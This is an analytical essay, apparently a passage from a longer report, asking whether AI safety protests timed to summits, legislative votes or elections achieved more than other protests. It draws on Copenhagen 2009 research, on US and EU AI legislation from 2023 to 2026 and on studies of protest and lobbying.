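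The numbers support McGregor's explanation of the first cuts. Three people had been approved for every place, so the UN would have had to turn thousands away even if nobody had protested. The later cuts are harder to explain by overcrowding alone, because a building for 15,000 could have held more than a few hundred campaigners, although the leaders' staff and security took up some of the room. Hadden adds that UN officials had expected trouble for weeks. They had issued rules in red capital letters forbidding "unapproved protest actions" inside the venue, and she describes the near-total ban of the final days as a panicked reaction.

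Friends of the Earth International is the clearest case of a group losing its place after protesting. On the Wednesday, security staff escorted out all its representatives after some had held flash protests inside the building, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. The group's members said they were surprised to lose their badges. But avoiding protest gave little protection, since Oxfam also lost nearly all its places.

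Some of those excluded got back in by joining government delegations. McGregor found that these delegations grew from 8,041 people to 10,591 after the restrictions were announced, and he suggests that more than 2,500 campaigners may have joined them. That estimate is probably too high, since some of the added delegates could have been officials travelling with their leaders. Still, the final list of Chinese delegates included two people from Greenpeace and one from WWF, who as delegation members had better access than observers normally get.

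The exclusions probably did little to change the accord, because the leaders negotiated it in a closed room. Rietig reports that even senior campaigners advising developing countries were left waiting in the main hall. The bigger effect was that poor countries lost practical help. A spokesman for Friends of the Earth said he had worked with negotiators who had no press officers of their own. Public scrutiny suffered less than campaigners had feared. The Climate Action Network, the main coalition of environmental groups, held a press conference half an hour after Obama announced the accord and called the agreement a "non-deal".

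The new tactics may have done more harm in the longer term. Hadden (2015), in *Implications for Climate Change Politics*, argues that they led the UN to police later conferences more strictly and to look for new procedures for dealing with campaign groups. Those restrictions would also have applied to groups that had never broken a rule.

### Did the crowds move governments?

Rietig found that demonstrations had little direct influence on delegates. Most treated them as background noise and a security problem, and saw no reason to ask their governments for new instructions. She writes that delegates might have responded to millions of people protesting for weeks.

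Rietig rates the indirect influence of protest at Copenhagen as moderate to high. Demonstrations gave television crews something to film in a negotiation that was otherwise hard to show. "The media loves that and the cameras capture the messages," the chief negotiator for the small island states told her. One attendee complained on a World Bank blog that the attention to demonstrations and police was out of all proportion to what was happening. Rietig argues that such coverage told leaders that their voters cared about the outcome.

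Rietig's best evidence is that many heads of government decided at short notice to attend instead of sending a minister, which she found by comparing the provisional list of participants with the final one. The Climate Action Network claimed credit at the time, saying that public pressure would bring more than 100 leaders to Copenhagen. But the lists alone don't show why leaders changed their plans. Rietig acknowledges that governments had worked to raise the profile of the meeting, and once some leaders had agreed to come, others had reason to attend too. Most of them must also have decided before the march on 12 December, so any pressure that brought them there came from the campaign of the preceding months.

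If campaigners did bring the leaders to Copenhagen, they contributed to their own exclusion, since the leaders' arrival was one reason access was restricted. The leaders also set aside the text that diplomats had spent two years preparing, including any wording campaigners had managed to add.

Rietig suggests that protest may have saved the talks from collapse by making it politically damaging for leaders to go home without an agreement. She bases this on her survey and on conversations with nine government representatives. Her claim is plausible, but leaders who need to announce something can announce a weak agreement, as they did in Copenhagen.

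Rietig's overall rating also calls for some caution. She measures the influence of protest by whether it was peaceful, its message was clear, the coverage was favourable, and politicians thought the crowd represented most voters. Protesters could meet all four conditions without changing any government's position, and Rietig writes that they did not change states' positions at Copenhagen. Using an older method, which looks for changes in the agenda, in national positions and in the final text, she rated the influence of protest as low.

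*The Power of Strategy* (Rietig, 2016), which extends her earlier study to 2012, is more sceptical. She writes that governments "frequently ignored" demonstrations and lobbying at the talks because delegates' mandates left them little leeway. She recommends early work at the national level, and treats heavy press attention at one summit as a way to influence what governments bring to the next. But she reports that public interest dropped after the high hopes for Copenhagen, and that the following year's conference in Cancún received little coverage.

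On 24 October 2009, six weeks before the summit opened, the campaign group 350.org held more than 5,000 events in 181 countries. It wanted governments to aim for no more than 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, a much stricter goal than the one they were considering. McGregor credits the campaign with helping to win the support of 112 countries by the end of the conference. But these did not include the United States, China, India or the EU, and the group's founder, Bill McKibben, remarked that they were the wrong 112. Rietig doubts that campaigners persuaded even the countries that signed up, since developing countries and environmental groups were drawing on the same scientific reports.

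### Groups inside and groups outside

Hadden attributes the turmoil at Copenhagen to a split in the climate movement between two networks. The Climate Action Network, with about 700 member groups, relied on scientific arguments and lobbying. Climate Justice Now!, a newer coalition, brought in people who had protested against the World Trade Organization. They saw climate change as an injustice to poor countries and were more willing to use direct action. The two networks rarely coordinated. During the march on 12 December, the radicals kept apart and finished about half a mile from the main crowd.

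*The fracturing of the climate network* (Busby, 2015) reviews a book based on a map of the ties between organisations, interviews with their staff and hundreds of hours spent watching them work. Groups with more ties in 2008 to organisations already using confrontational tactics were more likely to adopt those tactics in 2009. This suggests that groups chose to confront the summit largely because their allies were doing so, and less because they had worked out what would influence negotiators.

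Hadden argues that the split reduced the movement's influence because it could not present a united message. But she credits the radicals with spreading the language of "climate justice" to the media, other campaigners and some governments. Busby, who names Bolivia and Venezuela as early adopters, calls this "pretty slim pickings". He also doubts that a united movement would have secured a treaty, since the financial crisis and a new American administration had made one unattainable months earlier. He thinks governments respond to campaigners mainly when their leaders already sympathise and the movement's supporters matter in domestic politics, and that campaigners have little leverage when a request is very costly and the leaders oppose it.

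McGregor is more positive. Seven countries openly opposed the accord in the final session, and he thinks they might not have stood up to the largest powers without campaigners' support. If he is right, campaigners influenced a summit decision. The countries' opposition stopped the conference from adopting the accord, which pleased those who thought the text too weak but left the promised money for poor countries uncertain.

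Studies of climate activism in general show a similar gap between attention and policy. *The Impacts of Climate Activism*, a review of 50 studies, found strong evidence that activism shifts public opinion and media coverage, but only moderate evidence that it gets policymakers to talk more about climate change, which is itself far short of accepting a binding target. At the 2015 Paris conference, countries again set their own targets. Hadden (2016) later urged researchers, in *What Role for Non-State Actors in the New Climate Governance?*, to pay more attention to what campaigners achieve in national politics.

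In the school strikes that Greta Thunberg began in 2018, pupils protested on Fridays in their own towns. But organisers timed one of the largest strikes, on 20 September 2019, to come three days before the UN Climate Action Summit in New York. Millions of people took part, but neither China nor the United States announced a tougher emissions target at the summit.

### Would AI summits be different?

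AI summits should in some ways be easier to influence than climate summits, because governments do not usually arrive with a position that their parliament has approved, and the declarations are general. Rietig's results support an earlier finding by the political scientist Michele Betsill that campaign groups have more influence over abstract declarations than over agreements with specific pledges. Campaigners should therefore find it easier to win a sentence in an AI declaration than an emissions target, but the sentence would matter less because no treaty process would follow it up. Climate negotiators extended their talks for another year after Copenhagen, so campaigners could return to the same unresolved issues.

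AI protesters mostly cannot use the indirect route that Rietig describes for now. Their marches have been peaceful and their main demand is clear, but 20 people are too few to convince a minister that most voters agree with them. The most useful precedent from Copenhagen is probably the leaders' attendance, the decision that public pressure is most likely to have changed. PauseAI made a similar request before Seoul. However, the Copenhagen campaign had thousands of groups behind it, and the leaders it may have attracted still did not agree to what it wanted.

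AI safety groups also have fewer places at summits to lose. The host of an AI summit chooses the guests, so it can exclude a group without revoking anyone's badge. There is no sign that any group has lost an invitation because of protest so far. Larger protests would increase that risk, especially if some protesters tried to force their way in, because the restrictions at Copenhagen applied to lobbyists as well as radicals.

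Campaigners will face very different conditions under the next two hosts. Switzerland plans to hold consultations before the Geneva summit, at the stage when Rietig's findings suggest campaigners should make their case. The United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028, effectively bans street protest. When Dubai held the climate talks in 2023, campaigners with accreditation and permission could still demonstrate inside the UN-run site. The host runs an AI summit, so there may be no such site in 2028.

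## Did protest change what legislatures decided?

AI safety groups have rarely protested outside a legislature when it was deciding on a law. Between 2023 and 2025, legislators in the EU, Washington, California and New York settled several important AI measures, and there is no record of a large AI safety demonstration at any of those decisions. Supporters mostly made phone calls, wrote letters, signed petitions and lobbied. Two protests in 2026 came closer to a decision, but neither asked for something that legislators were about to vote on.

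The table lists the nearest street protest on record by a group campaigning on AI safety.

| Decision | Result | Nearest AI safety protest on record |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament's position on the AI Act, June 2023 | Adopted, 499 to 28 | Outside Microsoft's Brussels office, three weeks earlier (PauseAI) |
| European Parliament's final vote on the AI Act, March 2024 | Adopted, 523 to 46 | None |
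| California's SB 1047, August and September 2024 | Passed, then vetoed | None |
| US Senate vote on federal pre-emption, July 2025 | Clause removed, 99 to 1 | None, but some phone banking (Shu) |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Passed and signed | None about the bill |
| New York's RAISE Act, June to December 2025 | Passed, then signed with changes | None |
| European Parliament's first reading of the Digital Omnibus, March 2026 | Adopted, 569 to 45 | About 100 people in Brussels, a month earlier (PauseAI) |
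| US midterm elections, November 2026 | Democrats won both chambers | Walkouts across 50 cities and campuses, two weeks earlier (KQED) |

### Laws passed without marches

The EU passed the most far-reaching of these laws with almost no AI safety protest. PauseAI protested in Brussels in May 2023, three weeks before Parliament's first vote, but the group was trying to persuade a government to host a summit, and Parliament voted in Strasbourg.

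Companies and national governments fought over the text. In June 2023, executives from more than 150 European companies, including Siemens and Renault, signed a letter warning that Parliament's version would harm competitiveness. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation instead of binding rules for the models behind products like ChatGPT. The European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha had lobbied for lighter rules. Parliament's negotiators resisted, with support from scientists and digital rights groups. The December deal kept binding duties, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. Neither of Parliament's public votes took place during this dispute.

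California's SB 1047 gave campaigners a much clearer target. State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Both chambers passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of September to sign or veto it.

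The bill's sponsors counted more than 4,000 calls to Newsom's office that month and more than 7,000 names on a petition. Their list of supporters included several large unions, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies and over 180 artists, and they cited 77 per cent support among Californian voters. They did not mention a demonstration. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

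The campaigners asked the governor to sign the bill during the month when the decision was his alone, and he still vetoed it. Their 4,000 calls amounted to about one for every 10,000 Californians, so he could reasonably have concluded that few voters would punish a veto. A large march might have worried him more. But he was also hearing from some of the state's biggest companies and from senior members of his own party, and more calls would not have answered his objection to the bill's text.

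After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its supporters asked people to express their disappointment publicly, hoping politicians would take this into account on future bills. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which dropped the most contested duties. It required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. The bill drew on advice from an expert group Newsom set up after the veto, and Anthropic endorsed it.

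The milder text and the new allies explain the different result better than protest does, since no street protest was recorded at either decision. Guido Reichstadter was on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office that September, but he wanted the company to stop building frontier AI, which the bill would not have required. The complaints after the first veto may have made it more awkward for Newsom to veto a second bill. If so, campaigners gained something from pressure applied after the decision date.

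New York's RAISE Act, another bill on the safety of frontier models, passed both chambers in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. Unlike governors in most states, a New York governor can negotiate changes with legislative leaders after the final vote and before signing, and the legislature then passes those changes as a separate amendment. Technology companies and their trade groups pressed for a weaker law during those six months. On 12 December more than 150 parents, some of whom blamed chatbots or social media for a child's death, sent Hochul a letter asking her to sign the bill unchanged. She signed it the following week, with changes that brought it closer to California's law. Since she was already negotiating, she might well have signed without the parents' letter.

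### The fight over state laws

Companies that disliked these state laws could also ask Congress to override them, which is called federal pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose the clause, and 17 Republican governors later did the same. Child safety groups, unions and musicians' organisations objected too.

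Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law against AI imitations of musicians, negotiated a five-year version of the clause with Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate. She then abandoned the compromise and proposed removing the clause. The Senate agreed on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was less solid than the tally suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed.

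Shu lists phone banking by PauseAI, the youth group Encode Justice and others between 22 May and the day of the vote, but no street demonstration against the clause. Shu judged the campaign "mostly a higher-level policy push rather than a grassroots effort". The day before the vote, PauseAI protested in London about Google's safety report. The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, protested outside Sam Altman's house over his support for the budget bill, but this was six days after senators removed the clause.

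Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republican leaders were again seeking support for new pre-emption language. Congress did not adopt it. In December, President Trump issued an executive order that, according to a statement published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, "purports to block states from protecting their own residents". An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge the law in court.

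In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published the next version, a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Lobbying by state officials is the most likely explanation for the defeats of 2025. These officials had their own laws to protect, and many belonged to the same party as the senators they lobbied. Calls from the public may have helped, but nobody has separated their effect on senators from that of governors' letters urging the same vote.

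### Asking Parliament for a treaty

On 23 February 2026, PauseAI held a conference inside the European Parliament in Brussels and then demonstrated on the square outside for an hour. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* puts the crowd at around 100. The protesters wanted the EU to begin negotiating a global treaty to pause the development of AI systems beyond the current state of the art. On its event page, PauseAI also called for monitoring of computing power and mandatory safety evaluations. It described the demonstration there as the "culminating event" of a training weekend for volunteers, so PauseAI seems to have chosen the date to fit its own calendar rather than Parliament's.

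Parliament was working on the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to amend the AI Act that PauseAI's event page had not mentioned. The European Commission had proposed it in November 2025, mainly to postpone the act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and to simplify other duties. Executives from companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral had asked for a two-year pause in applying parts of the act. More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the Commission's plans. On 26 March, 31 days after the protest, Parliament adopted its first-reading position on the proposal by 569 votes to 45.

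Parliament could not have granted PauseAI's main request even if every member had agreed with it. The Commission recommends opening treaty negotiations, and the national governments in the Council authorise them. Parliament usually votes on an important treaty only once the text is finished. Before then, its members can pass a resolution urging the other institutions to act, put questions to the Commission, or lobby their own parties' ministers, and PauseAI could have asked for any of these.

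Several members were sympathetic. Ondřej Kolář said that "something terrible might happen" if politicians did not regulate the pace of development. Saskia Bricmont spoke of political momentum towards a moratorium. Brando Benifei, who had co-led Parliament's work on the AI Act, agreed that loss of control was a real threat. Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of Parliament, wanted a global approach. In PauseAI's account, none of the four promised to table a resolution or a question.

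They also made these remarks at the conference, before the demonstration began. PauseAI had invited them to hear Stuart Russell and others describe the danger, and members who thought the subject absurd had little reason to come. The remarks are therefore evidence that PauseAI could get a hearing inside Parliament, but not evidence of whether the crowd outside had any effect. The demonstration may have mattered more to Bricmont, who had told PauseAI that she needed to see public support. But a hundred people, many of them probably volunteers who had come for the training weekend, were only a small show of that support.

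Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told legislators at the meeting, who were then amending the AI Act, that it "was not designed to address the existential risk" from the race to superintelligence. A pause on frontier training would have been far outside the scope of a proposal about deadlines and simplification, but a narrower request about the most powerful models might have been admissible, and members would have had to accept or reject it. PauseAI UK took that approach with the British cyber bill. In late February a single sympathetic member could still have proposed an amendment, but by 26 March more than 260 of the members who voted for the omnibus would have had to switch sides to defeat it.

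Protesting for a treaty still has a purpose, because a group that responds only to pending bills will never put its main demand on the agenda. Fournes argued that the EU could start without the United States, whose representative had just rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit. He also pointed to Europe's leverage over chipmaking through ASML and its German optics supplier, Carl Zeiss. But the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, so the European Parliament isn't the best target for a campaign to use that leverage.

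In July 2025, voice actors in Mexico City protested after a public agency used a dead actor's voice without permission. According to Shu, they were campaigning for proposals before the city's legislature that would have required consent, attribution and royalties for the use of a person's voice. Their demand was better matched to a legislature because the city's legislators had the power to meet it, whether or not they did.

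### Two weeks before the midterms

Irreplaceable's walkouts of 20 October 2026 had a much larger coalition behind them. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen and Stop the AI Race. The coalition wanted to "Freeze AI Now" and let the public, rather than technology executives, decide what happened next.

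There is no reliable national total, but local turnout was modest where reporters described it. KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Dozens of students walked out at the State University of New York at Purchase, and others at Fordham University, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). Students there worried about entry-level jobs and AI's effect on people's ability to read and write. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) had reported similar plans two days earlier.

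Congress wasn't voting that day because its members had gone home to campaign. In September some House Democrats had asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). A protest at the Capitol before the recess could have supported that request. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus on what to pass, and Trump opposed regulation. By the end of the month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

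On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already unveiled a bill close to the protesters' demand. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

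The walkouts came too late to have prompted Sanders and Casar's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The public alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September may not explain it either, because Irreplaceable's page quotes a Sanders statement about the legislation and dates it to 3 September. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It was still unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risk seriously but did not endorse their ban, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

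Congress was away, but the walkouts could still have influenced candidates. Sanders had complained in September that "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, 2026). After the election he told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue "all over the country". Smith disagrees in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), writing that AI was rarely the headline issue. Smith's judgement is probably safer, because Sanders was promoting an AI bill.

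Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of their success to anger over AI data centres. AI companies had funded super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, and most of the Republicans they backed lost, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the AI and cryptocurrency industries together. Candidates they backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. The two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing campaigns and $28.3 million on the winning ones.

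There is little reason to credit the walkouts with any of this. Opposition to data centres was strong in many towns well before October. The protesters shared that grievance, and one sign outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". But two weeks is very little time to change a candidate's platform, and many Americans had already voted by post. A fairer test would compare candidates in districts that had a walkout with similar candidates elsewhere, and look for new promises on AI after 20 October, but no one has published such a comparison.

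The election did change what campaigners can ask for. *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that within days, incoming Democrats were preparing a series of bills to regulate the industry. In early December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on the party's plans to address the technology's most serious dangers. But Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that existing bills were still in committee. Any that Congress has not passed by early January, when the new members take their seats, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

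Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, that new legislation must also survive a presidential veto. Supporters of a freeze would need many Republican votes to override one, so protests in Republican districts could be more useful than another rally in San Francisco, whose representatives are Democrats.

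Irreplaceable models itself on the campaign for a nuclear freeze. It writes on its page that a million people gathered in New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982 and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The march was timed to a United Nations special session on disarmament, which ended without significant agreement. In August the House of Representatives defeated a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. That autumn, freeze measures were on the ballot in ten states and passed in nine. In May 1983 a newly elected House passed a weaker resolution by 278 to 149, but the Senate rejected it.

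The two superpowers signed no major treaty to eliminate nuclear weapons until 1987, after a change of leadership in Moscow. The precedent gives Irreplaceable some encouragement, because a large protest followed by an election preceded a real change in the House. It is much weaker evidence that the protest produced the arms reductions. The freeze campaign also had the ballot measures, which showed politicians exactly how many voters agreed with the marchers.

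### Studies of timing and persuasion

In a 2006 paper on when movements influence legislation, Sarah Soule and Brayden King followed the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equality between the sexes, through the American states between 1972 and 1982. Congress had approved it, but 38 state legislatures had to ratify it and only 35 did.

Soule and King reasoned that each stage of lawmaking is harder than the last. A single member can easily introduce a measure, but passing it takes a majority, and those who vote for it must answer for the consequences. They therefore expected legislators to be most open to a movement early on, and to pay more attention to the wider electorate as a final vote approached. Their results fitted this expectation, as movement organisations had the most influence in the early stages. King and other colleagues had found a similar pattern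 in a study of women's suffrage.

This is the best evidence that campaigners should act before a floor vote. PauseAI UK got an amendment debated but not adopted, as the finding would lead us to expect. But the finding concerns movement organisations more than crowds. A strong local organisation lobbies, recruits and campaigns at elections as well as marching, so the finding doesn't show whether a group should hold its demonstration in January or June. The amendment in the study was also a simple yes-or-no question that legislators could not rewrite. The early stages may matter even more for an AI bill with many clauses, because legislators can still change the wording then.

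Experiments on constituent contact suggest instead that contact in the days before a vote can change how legislators vote. The political scientist Daniel Bergan worked with groups that supported a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire in 2006. He randomly chose which legislators the groups' supporters would email, so any later difference in voting was likely to come from the emails. In his 2009 paper, he estimated that the emails raised support for the bill by about 20 percentage points.

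That is a large effect for a few emails, and New Hampshire may be an unusual case. Its lower house has 400 members, each representing a few thousand people. Members earn $100 a year and have no personal staff, so a handful of messages from voters may stand out. A member of Congress represents around 760,000 people and has aides to count the calls.

Bergan and Richard Cole later ran a similar test with telephone calls in Michigan, where legislators are full-time and represent far more people. They randomly chose which of the 148 legislators would receive calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the probability of a vote for the bill by about 12 percentage points, though with only 148 legislators, the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger. Legislators also risked less by supporting this bill than they would by voting to halt an industry, because few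 people are in favour of bullying.

*The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reported four later field experiments in two state legislatures, and lobbying had no detectable effect on legislators in any of them. Since journals and researchers tend to publish striking results first, the early estimates were probably too high. The null results don't prove that contact never works, because legislators, bills and methods of contact differ. But a campaign group should not plan on gaining 12 or 20 points from a round of calls. The 99 to 1 vote on pre-emption fits either set of results, since nearly every senator voted the same way whether or not anyone had called them.

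These experiments compare legislators who heard from constituents or lobbyists with legislators who did not. They are relevant to the phone banks of 2025 and the 4,000 calls to Newsom, but none of them involved a protest. A protest crowd may include people from anywhere, and its message is often broader than an email from an identifiable voter who wants a particular vote.

For a 2017 paper, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian national and regional legislators television news reports of a demonstration, varying how respectable, united, numerous and committed the protesters appeared. The legislators then said how important they thought the issue was, where they stood on it and what they intended to do. Larger and more united demonstrations moved all three answers towards the protesters, and size and unity had more effect than respectability or commitment.

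The politicians' existing opinions influenced them more than anything in the news reports. But the reports had similar effects on politicians who started out sympathetic and those who did not, which is encouraging for protesters who face a hostile legislature. The main limitation is that Wouters and Walgrave measured opinions and intentions straight after a news item and did not observe votes. A politician who means to raise an issue may drop it once party leaders object.

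The experimental results suggest that the small size of PauseAI's hour-long protest outside the European Parliament made it less persuasive. Only about 100 people came, though they all made the same demand. Irreplaceable's coalition could draw on large organisations, but its walkouts mixed concerns about extinction, jobs, schooling, water and surveillance, so a legislator could have been unsure which law the protesters wanted. Neither the experimental results nor the protests show how legislators weigh a small, clear demonstration against a large, vague one.

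The study most relevant to the midterm walkouts examined rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held across the United States on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing income tax returns. Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and Yanagizawa-Drott compared places where it rained that day with similar places where it stayed dry. Rain keeps people at home but has no other obvious connection with politics, so the comparison is rather like a randomized experiment on attendance.

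Where the weather was good and more people came, the local movement grew stronger and Republicans won more votes in the November 2010 midterm elections. Each additional protester was associated with well over one additional Republican vote. Sitting members of Congress from those districts also voted more conservatively. This is unusually strong evidence that protest can change what legislators do. The date helped, since tax day was an obvious occasion for a rally about taxes.

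But the tax day rallies did not coincide with a vote in Congress. They worked at least partly because they brought together people who went on to organise for more than 18 months before the election, and they took place in hundreds of towns with a single, familiar grievance. Irreplaceable left itself only two weeks for such organising. If its walkouts have a similar effect, it is more likely to appear in the 2028 elections, and only in places where the students and nurses who walked out in October are still meeting.

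## Did timing raise press coverage and turnout?

A protest that changes no decision can still reach newspaper readers with its argument or bring in people who come back for the next one. If timing a protest to a summit or a vote helps with this, such protests should attract more people or more reporters than those held at company offices or prompted by the news. They don't appear to. Reporters or organisers have put the crowd in the hundreds at three London protests about AI, all in 2026 and none of them timed to a summit or a vote. But AI protests were growing anyway, so a crowd in 2026 would probably have been larger than one in 2024 whether or not the protest was timed to an official event.

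### Past the company offices in February

On Saturday 28 February 2026, marchers gathered near OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road and walked through King's Cross to the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug and several smaller groups, including Assemble, which campaigns for citizens' assemblies (panels of ordinary people who deliberate on policy). Pull the Plug was a few months old. According to *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report in the AI newsletter Transformer, the group's founders were Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor.

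PauseAI explained on its sign-up page that it had chosen King's Cross because the big technology companies are there. It wanted their chief executives to support a pause in principle. The speeches covered much more. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the crowd that people with very different worries had all concluded that AI should slow down. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Afterwards, marchers sat in small groups to discuss their worries and what to do about them. One group reported that its members all agreed that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp.

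Most estimates of the crowd are close to 300. PauseAI said more than 300, and Transformer said about 300 at the peak. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), a first-time protester also guessed 300 and gave an 80 per cent chance that the true number was between 200 and 500. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covered the whole day, including the assembly, so it can be right even if no more than 300 people were there at once. In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a hostile Spectator piece, Evans (2026) mentioned a group of 100, but he was describing the rally before the march set off.

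Extinction Rebellion has published two contradictory crowd figures. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a media volunteer recalled marching with "thousands of other people". Another of the group's texts, which Salleh (2026) reposted to a mailing list in *for concern of biocultural regionalists*, gave a figure of nearly 300. No other estimate exceeds 500, so the volunteer was almost certainly wrong.

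The march was well covered for its size. Miller lists MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal among the outlets that reported on it. The first-time protester had also seen a surprisingly positive piece in South West Londoner, a local news site. Two days later, MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) carried the organisers' statement to professionals who follow regulation.

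The coverage might have been better in a quieter week. The US government was in a public fight with Anthropic over military uses of AI, and on the day of the march news broke that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared the company a supply chain risk. A full-time PauseAI volunteer, commenting on the first-time protester's post, thought the fight with Anthropic and the war with Iran had "diluted coverage some". The Anthropic dispute doesn't seem to have brought many people to the march. The marchers Transformer's reporter asked had not been following it, though the reporter had expected to hear about it in every conversation.

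No official decision was due that day. The New Delhi summit had been scheduled to end eight days earlier, and Parliament does not normally sit on Saturdays. PauseAI complained in its press release that the British government had not proposed a new AI law or even consulted on one, which left campaigners in London with few official dates to choose from.

### To Downing Street in November and December

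On Saturday 21 November, PauseAI's supporters met outside the BBC's headquarters and marched to the gates of Downing Street. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report by Turkey's state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, put the crowd in the hundreds. Mills puts it at around 1,000 and cites PauseAI's claim that the march was its largest rally to date, so the figure may also come from PauseAI. A crowd of 900 would fit both reports, but with such a wide range it is hard to say how much bigger the march was than February's.

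The speakers asked the government for stricter rules on AI. The closest thing to an official occasion for the march was a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for an AI law and an independent regulator. The committee can only make recommendations, and Anadolu Ajansı mentioned its report as background without suggesting that PauseAI had timed the march to it. The date more likely came from PauseAI UK's own plans. Miller had written in June that the group wanted to hold a large conference in London within six months, with a protest around the same time.

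Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led a march along the same route. Mills put the crowd in the hundreds and reported that police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon. The marchers included the activist Daze Aghaji and Duncan McCann, head of technology at the Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings court cases. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* called the march a "major national demonstration" and offered supporters bus places at whatever price they could afford. The group's sign-up form invited people to join blocs for climate campaigners, trade unionists and students, among others.

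The December march was not timed to an official event either. On its sign-up form, Pull the Plug asked the government to regulate AI but did not name a bill or a vote. The march led into the campaigners' own meeting at four o'clock about the results of what Pull the Plug called Britain's first major Citizens' Assembly on AI. The government had no duty to respond to those results.

These two marches followed the same route on the same day of the week, and organisers timed neither to a decision. If Mills is right about both crowds, one may still have been two or three times the size of the other. Differences in organisers, message and counting could therefore produce a gap as large as we might expect from a summit.

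### The four kinds of protest side by side

Comparing protests within London avoids confusing the effect of a date with the effect of a city. The table below lists London protests from each group except the vote-timed one, for which London has no protest on record. For that group, it uses the Brussels demonstration of February 2026 because it took place outside a legislature. The table lists the marches of November and December 2026 as unscheduled because no decision was due, though their organisers planned them well ahead.

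| Kind of protest | Place and date | People present | Press reports known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit-timed | Westminster, 13 May 2024 (Seoul) | About 20 (Gordon) | TIME, DailyAI |
| Summit-timed | Westminster, 21 November 2024 (San Francisco) | 10 (PauseAI) | None |
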